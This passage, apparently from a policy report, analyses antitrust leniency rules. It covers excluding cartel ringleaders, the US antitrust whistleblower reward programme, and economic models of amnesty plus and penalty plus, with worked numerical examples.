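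The European Commission later named both Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF as leaders of the vitamin cartel, which bears on why Roche did not report it to American prosecutors in 1997. If the Division had also seen two leaders, and Roche had not coerced anyone, the exclusion would not have barred Roche under the reading published the following year. Roche may not have known that in 1997, when it had only the policy's text to go on. Still, the exclusion is a weak explanation for Roche's silence, and Roche more likely expected the cartel to stay hidden.

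### Paying insiders

The Division's whistleblower programme applies a similar exclusion to individuals who want a reward. Mondaq's *DOJ's New Whistleblower Rewards Program Raises Stakes For Antitrust Compliance* dates the announcement to July 8, 2025 and reports that an individual who voluntarily provides original information may receive 15 to 30 percent of the money collected, if the case brings in at least $1 million. The Postal Service takes part because it has the legal power to pay whistleblowers and the Department of Justice does not. The violation must therefore affect the Postal Service, although the harm need not be material.

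The first reward followed in January 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles, had bought another auction platform whose employees were rigging bids with a second company. EBLOCK did not act immediately to stop them. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the whistleblower received $1 million. The Postal Service was involved because some documents used in the scheme had gone through the mail.

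Rewards could be far larger in a major cartel case. A reward of 15 to 30 percent of a fine the size of Bridgestone's $425 million would be roughly $64 million to $128 million.

The programme does exclude coercers and leaders. The agreement between the agencies, which LexBlog quotes, makes a whistleblower ineligible if he or she "coerced another party" or was "clearly the leader or originator" of the activity. LexBlog notes that this mirrors the leniency rule, but the word "clearly" works slightly differently in the two rules. A leniency applicant must clearly not have been the leader, so on a literal reading any doubt counts against the applicant, whereas a whistleblower loses the reward only if he or she clearly was the leader. The Division's narrow reading of the leniency rule probably removes most of this difference in practice.

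If the Division applied that reading to rewards, two executives at different companies could run a cartel together, and one of them could then report it and collect up to 30 percent of the fine, because neither was the sole leader. The Division might decide that this goes too far and read the exclusion more strictly for rewards than for leniency. The first award doesn't show how the Division reads the exclusion for rewards, because the recipient is anonymous.

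Less senior participants have a clearer route to payment. King & Spalding's article argues that a cartel participant can receive both a reward and individual leniency. Individual leniency is available only if the Division did not already know about the conduct, but someone who comes forward later can still qualify for a reward with new information, such as the names of other participants or the meaning of coded language. The author, who helped launch the programme, expects prosecutors to offer such people separate non-prosecution agreements, though the Division has not promised to.

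Officials say the prospect of payment is already prompting people to give tips. Assefi spoke of "a frenzy of people coming forward", according to Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook*. But he was promoting his own programme, and many tips may lead to few cases.

The rewards may matter most where a company is itself the ringleader. When a company obtains a leniency marker, its employees probably become ineligible for rewards, because they must then cooperate as part of its application. If the exclusion keeps the company out of leniency, its employees can still seek a reward until prosecutors subpoena them personally, and several can share one. The Division can therefore refuse leniency to the company that ran the cartel and still pay a subordinate who kept the cartel's records.

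## Economic models of amnesty plus and penalty plus

Case records can't show whether the two plus rules discourage second cartels or encourage them, so economists have modeled how a profit-seeking firm would respond to each rule. Most agree with prosecutors that the rules give a firm already convicted of one cartel more reason to confess to another. They are less optimistic about how the rules affect the firm's earlier decisions about whether to form a second cartel and whether to confess to the first.

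### After the first conviction

A simplified condition, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two rules work together. Suppose a firm has lost a case over its cartel in market 1 while its cartel in market 2 is still secret. It gains by confessing to the second cartel if

*dF₁ + q(1 + s)F₂ > V₂*

F₁ and F₂ are the ordinary fines for the two cartels. The amnesty plus discount, d, is a share of the first fine, and the penalty plus surcharge, s, is a share of the second. The chance that the authorities will find the second cartel anyway is q, and V₂ is the profit the firm expects from keeping that cartel going. The left side is what the firm saves by confessing. The firm gets a guaranteed discount on the first fine and, because the first to confess receives full immunity in market 2, avoids the risk of paying the second.

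Suppose the first fine is $100 million, with a 20 percent discount for confessing, and the second is $80 million, with a 50 percent surcharge if the firm stays silent and is caught. The chance of discovery is 10 percent, and the expected profit from staying silent is $30 million. With both rules in force, confessing saves the firm $20 million on the first fine and an expected $12 million on the second. The total of $32 million exceeds the expected profit, so the firm confesses. With either rule alone, the savings would be less than $30 million and the firm would stay silent.

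| Rules in force | Expected saving from confessing | Does the firm confess? | Chance of discovery above which it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $8 million | No | 29% |
| Penalty plus alone | $12 million | No | 22% |
| Amnesty plus alone | $28 million | No | 12% |
| Both | $32 million | Yes | 9% |

The last column accounts for the fall in V₂ as discovery becomes more likely. The second cartel earns the firm $33.3 million if it survives, so V₂ is $30 million when the chance of discovery is 10 percent.

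Amnesty plus provides most of the incentive to confess in this example, because the firm is sure of the discount but pays the surcharge only if the authorities find the second cartel. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, a dollar of surcharge adds ten cents to the expected fine. Penalty plus alone would need a surcharge of more than 275 percent to make the firm confess, while the harshest outcome in XYZ's case, a fine of $400 million instead of $160 million, was a surcharge of 150 percent. Amnesty plus alone would need a discount of just over 22 percent.

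If discovery is likely enough, the firm confesses without either rule. Interbrew, under investigation over Belgian beer, told the European Commission about a separate cartel among Luxembourg brewers, although European law offered no extra discount for doing so. The legal scholar Wouter Wils has made a similar argument against amnesty plus. He argued that after a first conviction, the authorities are more likely than usual to find the second cartel, so they have less need to reward a confession. In the example, the two rules change the firm's decision only when the chance of discovery is between 9 and 29 percent.

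### Whether to confess to the first cartel

The condition assumes a conviction in market 1, but that conviction may depend on somebody confessing. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg (2007), in *Leniency Programs in a Multimarket Setting*, examined how the plus rules affect that earlier confession. They believed theirs was the first economic analysis of either rule.

In their model, two identical firms run cartels together in two markets. They then learn that discovery is more likely than they had thought when they formed the cartels. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to report one cartel, both or neither. The first to report a cartel pays no fine for it, and if both report at once, each has an even chance of counting as first. If only one cartel is discovered, through a report or an investigation, the firms decide again whether to report the other. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg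 assumed that amnesty plus cancels the whole fine for the first cartel. With d set to 1, their condition for the second decision is the one above.

The model is solved backwards because a firm deciding whether to report cartel 1 will consider what its partner would do next. If the firm reports cartel 1 alone, it pays nothing, but its partner faces the full fine in market 1. Under amnesty plus, the partner can reduce that fine by reporting cartel 2. Reporting cartel 1 alone therefore puts cartel 2 at risk. Because the firm can foresee this, it will either report both cartels at once or report neither.

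The numerical example can show both outcomes. Suppose that cartel 1 earns each firm $25 million if it survives, and that the authorities investigate market 1 first. If the chance of discovery there is 20 percent, the expected profit and the expected fine are both $20 million. Above 20 percent, without the plus rules, the firm reports cartel 1 and continues with cartel 2.

With both plus rules, the firm chooses between reporting both cartels and staying silent. If it reports first, it has no fine and no profit. If it stays silent and the authorities find cartel 1, both firms rush to report cartel 2. The winner pays $80 million, the first fine less the discount. The loser pays $220 million, the first fine plus the second with its surcharge, so the average is $150 million. If the authorities don't find cartel 1, the firm can expect $47 million from the two cartels together. Staying silent is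 therefore better until the chance that the authorities find cartel 1 reaches about 24 percent.

| Chance that the authorities find cartel 1 | What the firm reports without the plus rules | What it reports with both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Neither cartel | Neither cartel |
| 20% to 24% | Cartel 1 | Neither cartel |
| Above 24% | Cartel 1 | Both cartels |

In the middle row, the plus rules deprive the authorities of a confession they would otherwise have received. The authorities may still find cartel 1 by themselves, and would then learn about cartel 2 as well, but this is unlikely. In the bottom row, the rules expose a cartel that would have stayed hidden. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg therefore called the overall effect on first confessions ambiguous. Firms are most likely to stay silent when the second cartel is very profitable, because a first confession would put that cartel at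 risk.

Firms sometimes confess to one cartel and keep another. According to Roux's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Leniency Programs, Antitrust Enforcement and Multimarket Contact*, Rhône-Poulenc was the first to obtain leniency over vitamins A and E, but gave no information about its part in a vitamin D3 cartel and went on colluding in methionine and methylglucamine. Prosecutors would say the plus rules exist to prevent this behaviour. Judging by the model, a firm in Rhône-Poulenc's position might have responded to stronger rules either by revealing everything or by not coming forward about vitamins A and E.

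In her thesis, Roux also varied the size of the discount and found a trade-off. A larger discount makes a convicted firm more willing to report its second cartel, but it also reduces the penalty for not reporting the first. In the example, raising the discount from 20 to 50 percent of the first fine would extend the middle row from 24 to about 26 percent. Cancelling the whole fine, as the 2007 model assumes, would extend it to about 30 percent.

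A heavier surcharge has the opposite effect on that row. Doubling it to 100 percent would lower the upper limit to about 22 percent, because losing the race to report cartel 2 becomes more expensive. But penalty plus also has a drawback. It makes firms report second cartels that they would otherwise have kept, so a first confession more often puts a second cartel at risk. In the example, this problem arises only when both rules apply. With amnesty plus alone, the convicted partner would not report cartel 2, and the firm could safely confess to cartel 1.

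Roux found a similar trade-off when one discovery leads investigators to look harder at the firm's other markets. The extra scrutiny makes a second confession more likely after a first conviction. But where the plus rules already discourage the first confession, the extra scrutiny makes them do so in more cases.

### Forming a second cartel to give it up

Amnesty plus may also affect how many cartels firms form. If the authorities catch a firm in one cartel, it can report a second in return for a smaller fine, so having a second cartel can reduce the fine it expects to pay for the first. AXA Research Fund's *The Effect of Amnesty Plus on Cartel Formation* explains that a second cartel is then worth its profits plus the option of reporting it for a smaller fine.

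Lefouili and Roux (2012), in *Leniency programs for multimarket firms*, studied this possibility in a model where firms interact repeatedly. They found that amnesty plus has two opposite effects, and that a larger discount strengthens both. It can help firms sustain cartels in several markets, because they can plan to report one if the authorities find another. It can also make cartels end sooner or form later, because firms are more likely to report a second cartel after the first is discovered.

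An earlier version of the work, a chapter in Roux's thesis written with Lefouili, sets out the assumptions. Two identical firms choose each year whether to collude in each of two markets. Market 1 is more profitable, and the fine in market 2 is larger relative to profit, so the cartel in market 2 is harder to sustain. Each year the authorities find each cartel with probability q, independently of the other. After a conviction in a market, the firms never collude there again. If one firm cheats, the other stops cooperating in both markets for good.

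Cheating pays well in the short run. A firm that undercuts its partner takes the whole market for a year, earning twice its usual cartel profit, and it can avoid the fine by reporting the cartel at the same time. A cartel in one market therefore holds together only if the firms care enough about future profits. If π is a firm's yearly profit from the cartel and F the fine, the firm must value a dollar of next year's profit at no less than

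*δ = (1 + qF/π) / (2(1 − q))*

Both a higher chance of discovery and a larger fine relative to profit raise this minimum.

Suppose each firm earns $100 million a year from cartel 1 and $40 million from cartel 2. The fine is $100 million for cartel 1 and $80 million for cartel 2, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent in each market. The firms must value next year's dollar at 61 cents or more to sustain cartel 1 by itself, and at 67 cents or more to sustain cartel 2. If they value it at 64 cents, they can sustain cartel 1 by itself but not cartel 2. They might still sustain both together, because a firm that cheated in market 2 would also lose its profits in market 1.

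Without amnesty plus, the two cartels are narrowly unstable, because continuing both is worth $278.7 million to each firm, while cheating in both markets and reporting both cartels is worth $280 million. If amnesty plus cancels the whole first fine, the value of continuing rises to $280.6 million, and both cartels survive. If the discount is only $20 million, the value of continuing falls to about $273 million, and the cartels are less stable than without amnesty plus.

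The difference arises when the authorities find cartel 1 but not cartel 2. Both firms then race to report cartel 2. One gets the discount on its first fine, and the other pays the fine for the second cartel. Neither knows which it will be, so each expects to gain half the discount and lose half the second fine. The race makes the firms better off on average if the discount is larger than the second fine, and worse off if it is smaller. When the discount is larger, a second cartel partly insures the firms against discovery of the first.

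This leads to Roux and Lefouili's rule that the discount on the first fine should be no larger than the fine the applicant would have paid for the second cartel. In their model, adding amnesty plus to a leniency programme under this rule never reduces the number of cartels deterred and may increase it. Amnesty plus can break up a cartel that the authorities have no chance of finding, provided they have a good enough chance of finding the same firms' other cartel.

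Lefouili and Roux had become more optimistic by then. In a version presented two years earlier, *Leniency Programs for Multimarket Firms* (2008), they had argued that amnesty plus deters cartels only under specific conditions and otherwise has no effect or makes them more stable. The discount is one setting that an authority can control.

Some real cases, such as Bridgestone's, would satisfy the rule at any discount. Its first fine was so small relative to its second that even cancelling the first would not have given the company a reason to form the second cartel. Hitachi's first fine was the larger of its two, and any discount above roughly 28 percent of it would have broken the rule. Brazil's fixed reduction and India's maximum both exceed that level. A country that sets the discount as a share of the first fine could avoid this problem by also capping the discount at the amount of the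 second fine.

The United States rightly gives less credit for reporting a minor cartel, but it doesn't publish the rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the discounts stay below the limit.

The worked example also suggests that the danger is modest. Cancelling the entire first fine raised the value of running both cartels by less than 1 percent, because the option to give up cartel 2 matters only in the 9 percent of years when the authorities find cartel 1 alone. This changed the outcome only because the firms were already close to sustaining both cartels.

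### Confessing to a small cartel to protect a large one

Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) argue in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* that penalty plus can also give firms a reason to sacrifice a cartel. Their model leaves out the amnesty plus discount and treats penalty plus mainly as a loss of later leniency. A firm convicted over product 1 must say whether it is also colluding in product 2, and if it denies this, it cannot later apply for leniency in product 2.

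The model is based on interviews with defence lawyers, who said that prosecutors ask about other products and that a company which denies colluding on those products may lose the chance of leniency for them. This assumption has probably become more realistic since 2022, because a company that knew about its second cartel when it denied it would now struggle to show that it had reported promptly.

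The model begins when the authorities open an investigation. Each firm's lawyers search for evidence and may not find enough to support a leniency application. If they find enough, they also learn almost exactly how likely a conviction would be if nobody confessed. The firm applies for leniency when that chance is high enough, and sooner if it fears that its partner will apply first.

Suppose a conviction costs a firm as much as an undetected cartel would earn it, leniency leaves it with no gain or loss, and its lawyers find enough evidence half the time. If its partner could not confess, the firm would apply once the chance of conviction passed 50 percent. The race to confess lowers that threshold to about 42 percent.

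Under penalty plus, the firm has to decide whether to confess to the cartel in product 2 before it knows whether the authorities will investigate that product. If the chance of an investigation is 30 percent, the chance of a conviction can't be more than 30 percent, even if the evidence is overwhelming. That is below 42 percent, so both firms deny the second cartel. After that, neither can confess, so neither has to worry that the other will. If all chances of conviction are equally likely at the outset, the authorities have a 15 percent chance of winning a conviction over product 2. Under ordinary leniency they would have had about 19 percent, because an investigation could still have started a race to confess.

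A rule meant to encourage confession can therefore help firms commit to staying silent. Marx and colleagues concluded that penalty plus makes convictions more likely for the first product but can make them less likely for the second. If the second product is much more valuable, firms might form a cartel in a minor product, confess to it and accept the consequences to protect the larger cartel. Marx and colleagues mention that a former Greek rule could have had the same effect because it barred companies with earlier cartel convictions from applying for leniency.

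Marx and colleagues acknowledged that firms could lose the incentive to create a sacrificial cartel if authorities looked more closely at their other products after a first conviction. In the example, if the chance of an investigation into product 2 is 20 percent before the conviction, the sacrifice is profitable only if that chance is below 20.7 percent afterwards. When all chances of conviction are equally likely, no values that satisfy the model's other assumptions make the sacrifice profitable if the chance of an investigation rises by more than about 7 percent of its original level.

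The margin is thin because the race to confess has some benefit for the firms. Each has a chance of receiving leniency, which it gives up by committing itself to silence. Since one cartel investigation often leads to another, a conviction probably raises the risk to a firm's other cartels by far more than 7 percent, so sacrificing a small cartel to protect a large one would be a considerable gamble. But closer scrutiny also makes firms less willing to apply for leniency in the first product.

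Firms' silence about product 2 also depends on fines being limited. Marx and colleagues noted that a firm might confess if the surcharge could rise without limit, but sentencing rules cap it. Under the earlier condition, the firm also stayed silent when there was no discount and the surcharge was 50 percent.

European records show that many firms have colluded in several products. In the Commission's decisions from 2001 to 2012, Akzo Nobel had taken part in cartels in nine products and received full immunity in three. Roche had taken part in thirteen and BASF in eleven, but neither received full immunity for any of them. In a presentation, Marshall (2015) asked whether applications from large serial colluders mean that leniency is working or that these firms are using it strategically. The European figures fit either explanation, and they can't be used to test the theory about penalty plus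 because the Commission has no such rule.

### Why the models and prosecutors disagree

Prosecutors usually describe how the plus rules work once a company is under investigation. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg, as well as Lefouili and Roux, agree with them about that stage. Their doubts are about what a firm does earlier, when it can anticipate how the rules will affect it and its partners. How serious those doubts are depends on several assumptions.

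Whether the plus rules discourage a first confession probably depends most on whether the same firms belong to both cartels. In Spratling's hypothetical case, the company that reported the widgets cartel did not compete in sprockets, so its confession put none of its own cartels at risk. In the model of Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg, the two firms are partners in both markets, and a firm that reports one cartel gives its partner a reason to report the other. The vitamins cartels resembled the model, with the same few companies colluding in one product after another. An industry where each firm faces different rivals in each product is closer to Spratling's case, and there the plus rules are less likely to discourage a first confession. The sacrificial cartel described by Marx and colleagues requires only a firm with another cartel to protect, whether or not its partners are the same in both.

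The economists also differ over how much cartel members trust each other. A firm often does best by doing what its partner does, whether that is staying silent or confessing. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg assumed that firms in this position coordinate on silence, which is better for both. Hammond's account of the race to confess assumes instead that members who can't be sure of each other will confess out of fear. Marx and colleagues allowed for some of that fear, which is why the firms in their model apply at 42 percent and not at 50. If cartel members are as nervous as Hammond believed, firms will confess in some cases where Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg predict silence.

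Both the 2007 and 2010 versions of the two-stage model assume that, without plus rules, a firm can confess to one cartel and hide another. They also assume that amnesty plus and penalty plus are the only relevant differences between American and European leniency. But Roux describes what American lawyers call the omnibus question, in which prosecutors ask a leniency applicant's representatives whether they know of collusion in any other market. An applicant that answers untruthfully can lose its leniency. If firms take that threat seriously, a first confession in the United States already puts their other cartels at risk, and the plus rules do less additional harm than the comparison with Europe suggests.

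Firms can also make their cartels harder to link. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Organization of Multiproduct Firms* (Dargaud and Jacques, 2020) studies firms that put different people in charge of each cartel so that an investigation of one does not spread to the others. This would lower the chance of discovery in the second market and make a confession there less likely under any of the models. It would also make it safer to sacrifice a small cartel, since investigators would find less there to lead them to another market.

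The models treat each firm as a single decision-maker that weighs profits against fines. Hammond put more weight on executives' fear of prison, which a company cannot offset with profits from another cartel. An executive who could go to jail over the second cartel may want to confess even when the company would do better by staying silent. Victims' claims for damages discourage confession, and the illustrative condition leaves out that cost.

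No one has measured the net effect of these influences in real companies. *Fighting Multi-Market Cartels* compared the American and European programmes in a laboratory and found that amnesty plus led to more reporting both before and after a first cartel was discovered. The results did not confirm that amnesty plus encourages cartels to form.

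## Economic models of excluding ringleaders

Economists who model the ringleader exclusion find that it has opposing effects. A company that leads a cartel gives up its chance of leniency, so fewer companies may be willing to start one. But once the cartel exists, its leader cannot get leniency by reporting it, so the other members can trust the leader more. Clemens and Rau (2019) add in *Could denying leniency to cartel ringleaders create trust among cartel members?* that exclusion leaves fewer companies that might report the cartel.

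### Fewer possible informants

Suppose a cartel has three members, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. If the leader cannot receive leniency and therefore never reports, two possible informants remain, and the chance falls to 19 percent. In a two-firm cartel whose leader is ineligible, there is only one possible informant, and the chance is 10 percent.

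To see who would be punished in the same example, suppose that every report leads to a conviction, the first company to report pays nothing, a random draw breaks ties, and the authorities detect no cartels on their own.

| Three-member cartel | All members eligible | Leader excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody reports | 27.1% | 19% |
| Leader's chance of punishment | 18.1% | 19% |
| Each other member's chance of punishment | 18.1% | 9.5% |

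Exclusion raises the leader's risk by less than one percentage point, because the leader probably wouldn't have used leniency anyway. It cuts the risk for the other two members by almost half. On these numbers, the rule would hardly discourage leading a cartel and would make joining one more attractive.

Exclusion has a different effect when an investigation makes everyone rush to confess. If all three members are eligible and equally quick, each has a one-in-three chance of immunity, so the leader has a 67 percent chance of punishment. Excluding the leader raises that to 100 percent and lowers the risk for each of the others to 50 percent. The rule therefore deters leaders mainly when an investigation and a race to confess are likely.

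Treating the members' decisions as independent is a simplification, since members also report for fear that others will. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which this fear was the main reason leniency deterred cartels. If removing the threat that the leader would report halved each remaining member's chance of reporting to 5 percent, the chance of any report would fall to just under 10 percent. Excluding the leader also makes reporting more attractive, because a member that decides to report has one fewer rival to beat.

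### When exclusion raises the cartel's price

Bos and Wandschneider, who surveyed the European ringleader cases, also modeled how exclusion affects the price a cartel can charge. In their model, at least three firms of different sizes sell the same product and share the cartel's profits in proportion to their production capacity. The cartel may be convicted in any period, and larger firms pay larger fines. A firm that undercuts the others sells everything it can produce, but the cartel then collapses.

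A firm stays loyal if

*(p − c)(D/K − 1 + δ(1 − α)) ≥ δα(1 − β)F/k*

Here p is the cartel's price, c the cost of making one unit, D the quantity sold at that price and K the firms' total capacity. The chance of conviction is α, and δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. F is the firm's fine, k its capacity and β the share of the fine it expects to avoid through leniency. The left side is the same for every firm, so the firm most tempted to cheat is the one with the highest expected fine per unit of capacity. The cartel can't raise its price above the level at which that firm would still choose not to cheat.

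Exclusion lowers β for the leader, which makes the leader harder to keep loyal to the cartel. It raises β for ordinary members, because they have one fewer rival in the race to confess. The effect on the cartel price depends on which firm was limiting how high it could go.

Suppose three firms have equal chances of winning a race for full immunity, so each expects to pay two-thirds of its fine after a conviction. If the leader is ineligible, it expects to pay its whole fine, and the other two expect to pay half of theirs. The other two firms' fines are $10 per unit of capacity.

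| Leader's fine per unit | Highest expected fine per unit, all eligible | Highest expected fine per unit, leader excluded | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.67 | $10 | Falls |
| $8 | $6.67 | $8 | Falls |
| $6 | $6.67 | $6 | Rises |

In the last row, the ordinary members had been holding the price down. Exclusion reduces their expected fine to $5, and the leader's fine is low enough that it still accepts a higher price than they previously would. In general, exclusion raises the price if the leader's fine per unit is less than (1 − β)/(1 − βₗ) times that of the firm most tempted to cheat, where βₗ is the leader's expected saving under exclusion. In this example the ratio is two-thirds. The cartel must also have been charging less than the monopoly price, or it would have no reason to charge more.

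If fines are proportional to size, exclusion never raises the price in this model, so Bos and Wandschneider recommend proportional fines wherever the law excludes leaders. Exclusion should mostly not raise the price under American fines, since the sentencing rules usually make a large leader's fine at least proportional. It could still do so when the leader is small, because the leader's fine per unit might be well below that of its largest partner.

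The members might also pay one of the firms to take on the leader's risk. Suppose the three firms face fines of $30 million, $90 million and $90 million. If all are eligible for leniency, they expect to pay $140 million in total after a conviction. If the smallest firm leads and loses its eligibility, the total falls to $120 million, and the other two save enough to compensate it. If a large firm leads, the total rises to $150 million. Bos and Wandschneider thought such payments unlikely, since real leaders are usually large and cartels often collapse over bargaining. The Division also might not treat a small, paid organiser as the leader, because its test depends on influence over the others.

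The model takes the cartel and its leader as given, so it is of little help in predicting whether anyone would have agreed to lead. It also assumes the size of exclusion's effect on each firm's expected saving from leniency, and does not model the decision to confess.

### Starting a cartel and confessing to it

*Denying Leniency to Cartel Instigators* (Chen, Ghosh and Ross, 2015) models both decisions. In the 2013 draft, one of two identical firms proposes a cartel, and the other accepts or refuses. Each year the authorities may open an investigation. Either firm can then confess, which guarantees a conviction, and the first to confess pays no fine. If both stay silent, the authorities may still win a conviction. Cheating or a conviction ends the cartel permanently.

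When both firms are eligible, each may stay silent if it trusts the other to do the same, or confess if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues assumed that each chooses as if its partner were equally likely to do either. Let g be a firm's yearly gain from colluding, a the chance of an investigation and r the chance of a conviction if nobody confesses. Both firms confess under investigation if the fine is at least

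*2δ(1 − r)g / ((1 − δ)(1 + 2r) + 3δra)*

If the instigator is ineligible, it has no reason to confess, and its partner knows this. The partner confesses only if the fine is at least

*δ(1 − r)g / (r(1 − δ + δa))*

The threshold is always higher when the instigator is ineligible for leniency than when both firms are eligible. Suppose each firm gains $10 million a year and values a dollar of next year's profit at 80 cents, the chance of an investigation is 10 percent, and the chance of a conviction without a confession is 20 percent. The threshold is then about $39 million when both firms are eligible and $114 million when the instigator is not.

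If the fine is $60 million, a firm that thinks its partner might well confess expects to lose $15 million by confessing and $23 million by staying silent, so it confesses. If its partner is an instigator who is ineligible for leniency, the firm expects to lose nothing by confessing but to gain about $14 million by staying silent ($26 million in expected future profit minus an expected fine of $12 million), so it stays silent.

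| Chance of investigation | Fine | Both firms eligible | Instigator excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | Cartel forms, and both confess if investigated | Cartel forms, and both stay silent |
| 10% | $150 million | Cartel forms, and both confess if investigated | No cartel |
| 40% | $55 million | No cartel | Cartel forms, and both stay silent |

With the $150 million fine, excluding the instigator from leniency deters the cartel, as officials intend. If both firms are eligible, each has an even chance of immunity and expects to pay $7.5 million a year in fines, which is less than it gains from the cartel. If the instigator is ineligible, it expects to pay $15 million a year because its partner will confess, so it never proposes the cartel.

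In the last row, excluding the instigator from leniency leads the firms to form a cartel. If both firms are eligible, they expect a race to confess and average fines of $11 million a year, which is more than the cartel is worth. If the instigator is ineligible, each firm expects the other to stay silent, and the expected fine falls to $4.4 million. The case shows that distrust can prevent a cartel as well as break one up, although its 40 percent chance of investigation is unrealistically high for most industries.

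The effect of exclusion depends largely on how much the firms would otherwise fear being reported by each other. If they already trusted each other to stay silent, exclusion would change nothing in the first and third rows, but it would still prevent the cartel in the second. The usual objection to exclusion, that it builds trust, is therefore weakest where cartel members already trust each other.

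The model also fits the American rule poorly, because the Division would normally treat both members of a two-firm cartel as eligible. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that in a larger cartel, the members other than the instigator would still have reason to fear each other. They concluded that it was very hard to make a strong case that excluding ringleaders improves deterrence or detection.

### Cheating and confessing together

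In that model, firms can confess only after an investigation has opened. In Lefouili and Roux's model, a firm can also avoid the fine by reporting the cartel as it undercuts its partner. Harrington (2008) called this benefit the "Deviator Amnesty Effect". A ringleader excluded from leniency loses this benefit, so exclusion can make it less likely to cheat on the cartel even if no firm fears that another will confess first.

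In *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies*, Charistos (2019) added early confession to a model of two firms. He compared full exclusion with a partial version in which the leader can receive leniency only if it reports before an investigation. The firms in his model trust each other to stay silent under investigation whenever silence is better for both. Fines are proportional to profit, so a firm that doubles its profit by cheating also doubles its fine if convicted.

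The chance of an investigation is a, and φ is the fine as a multiple of a firm's yearly cartel profit. When either firm has enough evidence to convict the other and the fine is high enough to make an eligible firm confess under investigation, the cartel lasts only if firms value next year's dollar at or above the following minimum.

| Who can receive leniency | Minimum value of next year's dollar | With a = 10% and φ = 3 |
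|---|---|---|
| Either firm | (1 + aφ/2) / (2(1 − a)) | 64 cents |
| Never the leader | 1 / (2(1 − a)) | 56 cents |
| The leader only before an investigation | (1 + aφ) / (2(1 − a)) | 72 cents |

The example assumes that the authorities would convict a silent cartel 80 percent of the time. A higher minimum level of patience is better for the authorities because fewer firms meet it. Full exclusion is the worst of the three policies in the example. The leader expects to pay more if it stays loyal, but also if it cheats, because its partner will confess if an investigation opens. Both payoffs fall by 30 percent, so the leader has no more reason to leave the cartel than it would without fines.

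Under partial exclusion, the leader's payoff from loyalty still falls by 30 percent, but the leader can cheat, report the cartel and pay nothing, which makes betrayal much more attractive. Applied to the American program, partial exclusion would make leaders eligible for Type A leniency but not Type B, roughly the reverse of the Division's policy before 2022.

If a cartel forms despite partial exclusion, the leader won't help once an investigation has begun, so the authorities must rely on the other firm's evidence. If that evidence is weak, more existing cartels will escape conviction than if both firms were eligible for leniency. Charistos found no difference between the three policies when fines are too low to make anyone confess under investigation.

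### The arguments of trust and fairness

The legal scholar Christopher Leslie argued in *Antitrust Amnesty, Game Theory, and Cartel Stability* (2006) that ringleaders should be eligible for leniency. According to Bos and Wandschneider, he favoured this because it would make cartel members distrust each other.

There is a strong argument that excluding ringleaders from leniency can help cartels hold together. Cartel members can't go to court when a partner breaks its word, and a promise not to confess is hard to believe while a confession brings immunity. Exclusion makes the leader's promise believable, and the leader is often the member whose silence the others most need. If leaders are eligible for leniency, a company that lets another firm organise the cartel also gives that firm the evidence to convict it.

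Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they allowed the two firms to differ. One firm may be so tempted to cheat that no cartel can last. If that firm becomes the instigator, it loses its eligibility for leniency and gains less from cheating. It could in effect use the exclusion to prove to its partner that it is trustworthy, and the partner may then be willing to collude.

The case for barring ringleaders from leniency rests on the principle that those most responsible for a crime should not escape the punishment that others receive. Wandschneider (2014), in *Four Essays on Optimal Antitrust Enforcement*, notes that American sentencing rules treat an offence as more serious for its organisers, leaders and managers. Judges consider, among other things, who recruited the accomplices and who claimed a larger share of the proceeds. Leniency for leaders can reverse that ranking, because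 an organiser that took the largest share of the profits can go free by testifying against the companies it recruited. The organiser also has an advantage in applying first, because it knows the whole scheme and may be the first to see that it is failing.

This argument doesn't depend on exclusion deterring cartels. Someone could accept that the rule prevents some convictions and still think it wrong for the state to make such a bargain with the organiser. Chen and colleagues suspected that some of the exclusions came from "moral distaste" of this kind rather than a careful study of the effects.

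The fairness argument justifies punishing leaders more heavily more convincingly than it justifies refusing them immunity. If exclusion keeps a cartel hidden, the leader keeps its profits along with everyone else, and the victims get nothing. In the three-member example, the rule made the leader barely more likely to be punished and its recruits much less likely. Shiraishi's *Should the ringleader be excluded from leniency?* reviews the economic research and favours combining heavy punishment for ringleaders with access to leniency, which is much the same as what the European Commission already does.

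Shiraishi also thought the American changes of 2022 were an improvement, provided the Division resolves doubtful cases in the applicant's favour. In his view, they shifted the test from who proposed the cartel to who had real influence over the other members.

### When exclusion is more likely to help

Exclusion is most likely to prevent a cartel that could not exist without a leader. If several companies could lead, or could share the role, deterring one of them achieves little. The American rule even encourages companies to share leadership, because joint leaders remain eligible for leniency.

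Davies and De, in *Ringleaders in larger number, asymmetric cartels*, examined 89 European cartels and found that ringleaders were more likely in cartels with many members of very unequal size. Such cartels are the hardest to hold together, so they may well need a leader most. The pattern was especially clear for leaders who behaved aggressively rather than merely organised.

Losing the leader as an informant also matters less in a large cartel. If each of ten members has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting, exclusion lowers the chance of a report only from 65 to 61 percent, and each of the other nine still has reason to fear that another will report first. In a cartel of two, exclusion lowers the chance from 19 to 10 percent, and the remaining member no longer has to worry that the leader will report first.

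Those figures assume that every member's evidence is equally good. Suppose instead that, in the three-member cartel, the leader's evidence always secures a conviction, while a case built on the other members' evidence succeeds 60 percent of the time. Exclusion then reduces the chance of a conviction from about 20 percent to 11 percent, a larger proportional fall than with equally good evidence. Since European ringleaders often ran meetings and handled communications, they may often have better evidence than other members.

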